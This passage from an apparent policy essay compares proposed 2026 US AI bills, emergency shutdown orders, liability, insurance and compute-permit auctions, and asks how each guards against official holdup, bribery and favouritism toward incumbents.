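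The speed limit gives officials fewer decisions to sell. Every developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, but could sell the model in the meantime. Nobody would have to approve anything at the end of the wait. However, a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and an official could offer to spare a developer the extension. Any extension should therefore apply to all developers at once.

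The waiting period may not delay AI progress much, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent.

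The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed protections. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. This requirement would block a common form of holdup, in which officials keep adding demands.

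If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could not issue a final order before deciding. If the 45-day provisional order expired before the Secretary decided, no final order could replace it. This would give officials a strong reason to hurry, but a late hearing could let a dangerous model return. By the logic of the deadline example, it would be better to send the unfinished case to a judge and keep the restriction for a few more days.

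The bill's worst gap is that no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the order lapsed first, a court might never review it. The exception for constitutional claims appears to cover challenges to the law and the Secretary's authority, but it might not cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation for criticism. The Secretary would not have to publish the order, though Congress would get a copy within three days. A 45-day order would cost the developer of the $3.5 billion model in the earlier example about $510 million, so an official could gain a lot of bargaining power by threatening to issue one.

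Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a valuable response to the improvised use of export controls in June 2026. But an official who claimed a smaller danger could still use other laws, without these protections. Congress could fix this by extending the clause to every restriction based on a model's safety or security.

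The FRONTIER Act also leaves some room for capture. An evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A large company could point to the benefits for its 100 million customers, while an equally risky newcomer would have fewer benefits to show. The government could raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Companies could therefore lobby for exemptions, and officials could not extend the rules to a small developer with a dangerous model. Victims could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This may encourage more evaluators to enter the market, but it removes a reason for them to be careful.

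The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after an incident. The triggers include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. This limits discretion because a past event is easier to verify than a forecast. But the triggers also include a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which an official could apply to many ordinary failures. Waiting for an incident is a serious weakness for safety, because a laboratory test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen would not be enough.

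Shutdown orders under this bill would have no expiry date. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. Keeping a dangerous model shut down by default makes sense for five days but not for five months. The developer could go to a federal appeals court immediately, which is better protection than the FRONTIER Act offers at that stage. If Congress passed both bills, two departments might each be able to stop the same model and ask for something in return for lifting its order.

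| Proposal | When could officials stop a model? | When would the restriction end? | Could a court intervene early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | After a listed violation | Depends on the remedy, and emergency orders could expire | Yes, under the court options |
| Amodei's November plan | When the risk to the public is unacceptable | Not specified | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | When catastrophe is imminent | After 45 days, then 90 days unless renewed | Mostly not during the first 45 days |
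| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident | No set date | Yes |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the broad draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, has stronger whistleblower rules. The draft dates from 2 June and is 269 pages long, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bills, praises the draft for covering the whole industry and for giving employees rights they could not sign away. The FRONTIER Act left out these protections, even though it would set up a confidential channel for reporting incidents. Restoring them would be one of the easiest ways to improve the Act.

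The Atlantic Council would have emergency orders expire sooner, after 30 days, unless officials renewed them with new evidence. It wants this limit partly to prevent an order from becoming an "open-ended bargaining chip". A 30-day order would still cost the developer in the example $350 million, so the limit reduces the threat without removing it. The Atlantic Council also wants the Commerce Department's testing centre to make a written safety finding before the department's export office can enforce a restriction. An official who wanted a favour would then need help from the testers.

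The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction, which would help against a president who abused the power to impose one. But a blocked developer would then have a reason to give money to every legislator whose vote it needed, which is how McChesney's "milker bills" work. Congress would do better to rewrite the general rule than to vote on individual models.

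None of these bills appears to have become law. In August, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors was pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled by 30 November. Democrats take control of both houses in January, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors have to reintroduce them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the Anthropic CEO's plan had a "chilly reception" outside the company, and Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passes.

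### Would liability, insurance or auctions leave less to extract?

Under a liability rule, a developer can release its model without a permit but must pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Officials therefore have no permit to withhold. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares this approach with safety regulation. Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, which is often true in AI, but it works badly when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

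Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though this would reduce expected harm by five times the safeguard's cost. A developer worth $1 trillion would buy the safeguard if it expected to be held responsible. Liability therefore gives the richest developers a stronger incentive to prevent harm than it gives a start-up with an equally dangerous model.

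In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei supports both regulation and liability. He argues that liability alone cannot ensure safety, but that obeying AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Withholding that protection also leaves politicians less to sell, since a legal shield would be a valuable favour that they could threaten to remove.

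Compulsory insurance could make a small developer take into account more of the harm its models could cause. Insurers would charge more for riskier models, and a developer could switch insurers if one demanded a favour. Competition between insurers is less dangerous than competition between permit offices, because an insurer that covers a harmful model has to pay the claim.

An insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $1 billion and the possible harm is $100 billion, the insurer has a financial stake in only 1% of the loss. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Insurance is therefore much better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to an engineered epidemic. If the law bans uninsured models, insurers also become private licensors, and a developer with only one willing insurer is again exposed to holdup.

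If a government limited the total amount of computing power, auctioning the permits could help, because officials would otherwise have to decide who got them. Lifland prefers such limits for AI research, while Amodei would rather block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety measures. A limit on computing power would leave officials less discretion than a capability threshold, because it is easier to count chips than to assess how dangerous a model is.

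Suppose the government issues permits for a million new chips a year, each worth $10,000. If it gives them away according to past use, a company that used 60% of last year's chips receives $6 billion worth of permits for free. A newcomer that needs 20,000 chips has to buy its permits from competitors for $200 million. Companies that expected this rule would also buy chips they did not need, to increase their future share. Krueger described the same waste when companies built factories to qualify for import licences.

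In an auction, the newcomer and the established company would pay the same price, and the $10 billion would go to the treasury. No official would choose the winners. But a rich company might buy extra permits to keep chips away from competitors, so the government should limit each bidder's share. An auction also cannot replace a safety test, because the highest bidder may be the most reckless. American export permits are poorly suited to auctions, since charging for them could violate the constitutional ban on export taxes.

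### What each safeguard protects against

| Safeguard | Holdup | Bribery | Incumbent protection | Unsafe release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Fewer invented objections | False passes are easier to spot | Helps firms without contacts | Worse if developers see the exact test |
| Written reasons | A court can check a refusal | Helps if approvals need reasons too | Little effect | Little cost, if emergencies allow brief reasons |
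| Equal treatment | Protects critics of the government | Special favours stand out | Helps newcomers | Worse if it delays action on one model |
| Deadline, then second reviewers | Limits delay | Less reason to pay for speed | Helps firms that cannot wait | Safer than automatic approval |
| Court enforcement | Weakens threats | Does not catch a false pass | Favours firms with good lawyers | Worse if courts are slow |
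| Orders that expire | Limits the loss | Little effect | Little effect | Worse if officials fail to renew in time |
| Contact logs | Exposes side demands | Exposes private meetings | Exposes rivals' lobbying | Little cost, if security details stay secret |
| Limits on job moves | Little effect | Makes a promised job worth less | Weakens ties to large firms | Worse if the agency loses experts |
| Fixed fees | Rules out revenue shares | Little effect | Hard on small firms if too high | Worse if they do not cover testing |
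| Whistleblower protection | Exposes demands | Makes secret deals riskier | Little effect | Reveals hidden dangers |
| Random assignment and pooled pay for evaluators | Evaluators cannot raise their fees | No reward for leniency | Little effect | Fewer false passes |
| Liability and insurance | No official permit to withhold | No official pass to buy | Premiums may burden small firms | Weak against harm nobody can pay for |
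| Auctioned compute permits | Officials do not set each price | Officials do not choose winners | Better than past use, with a limit per bidder | Needs a separate safety test |
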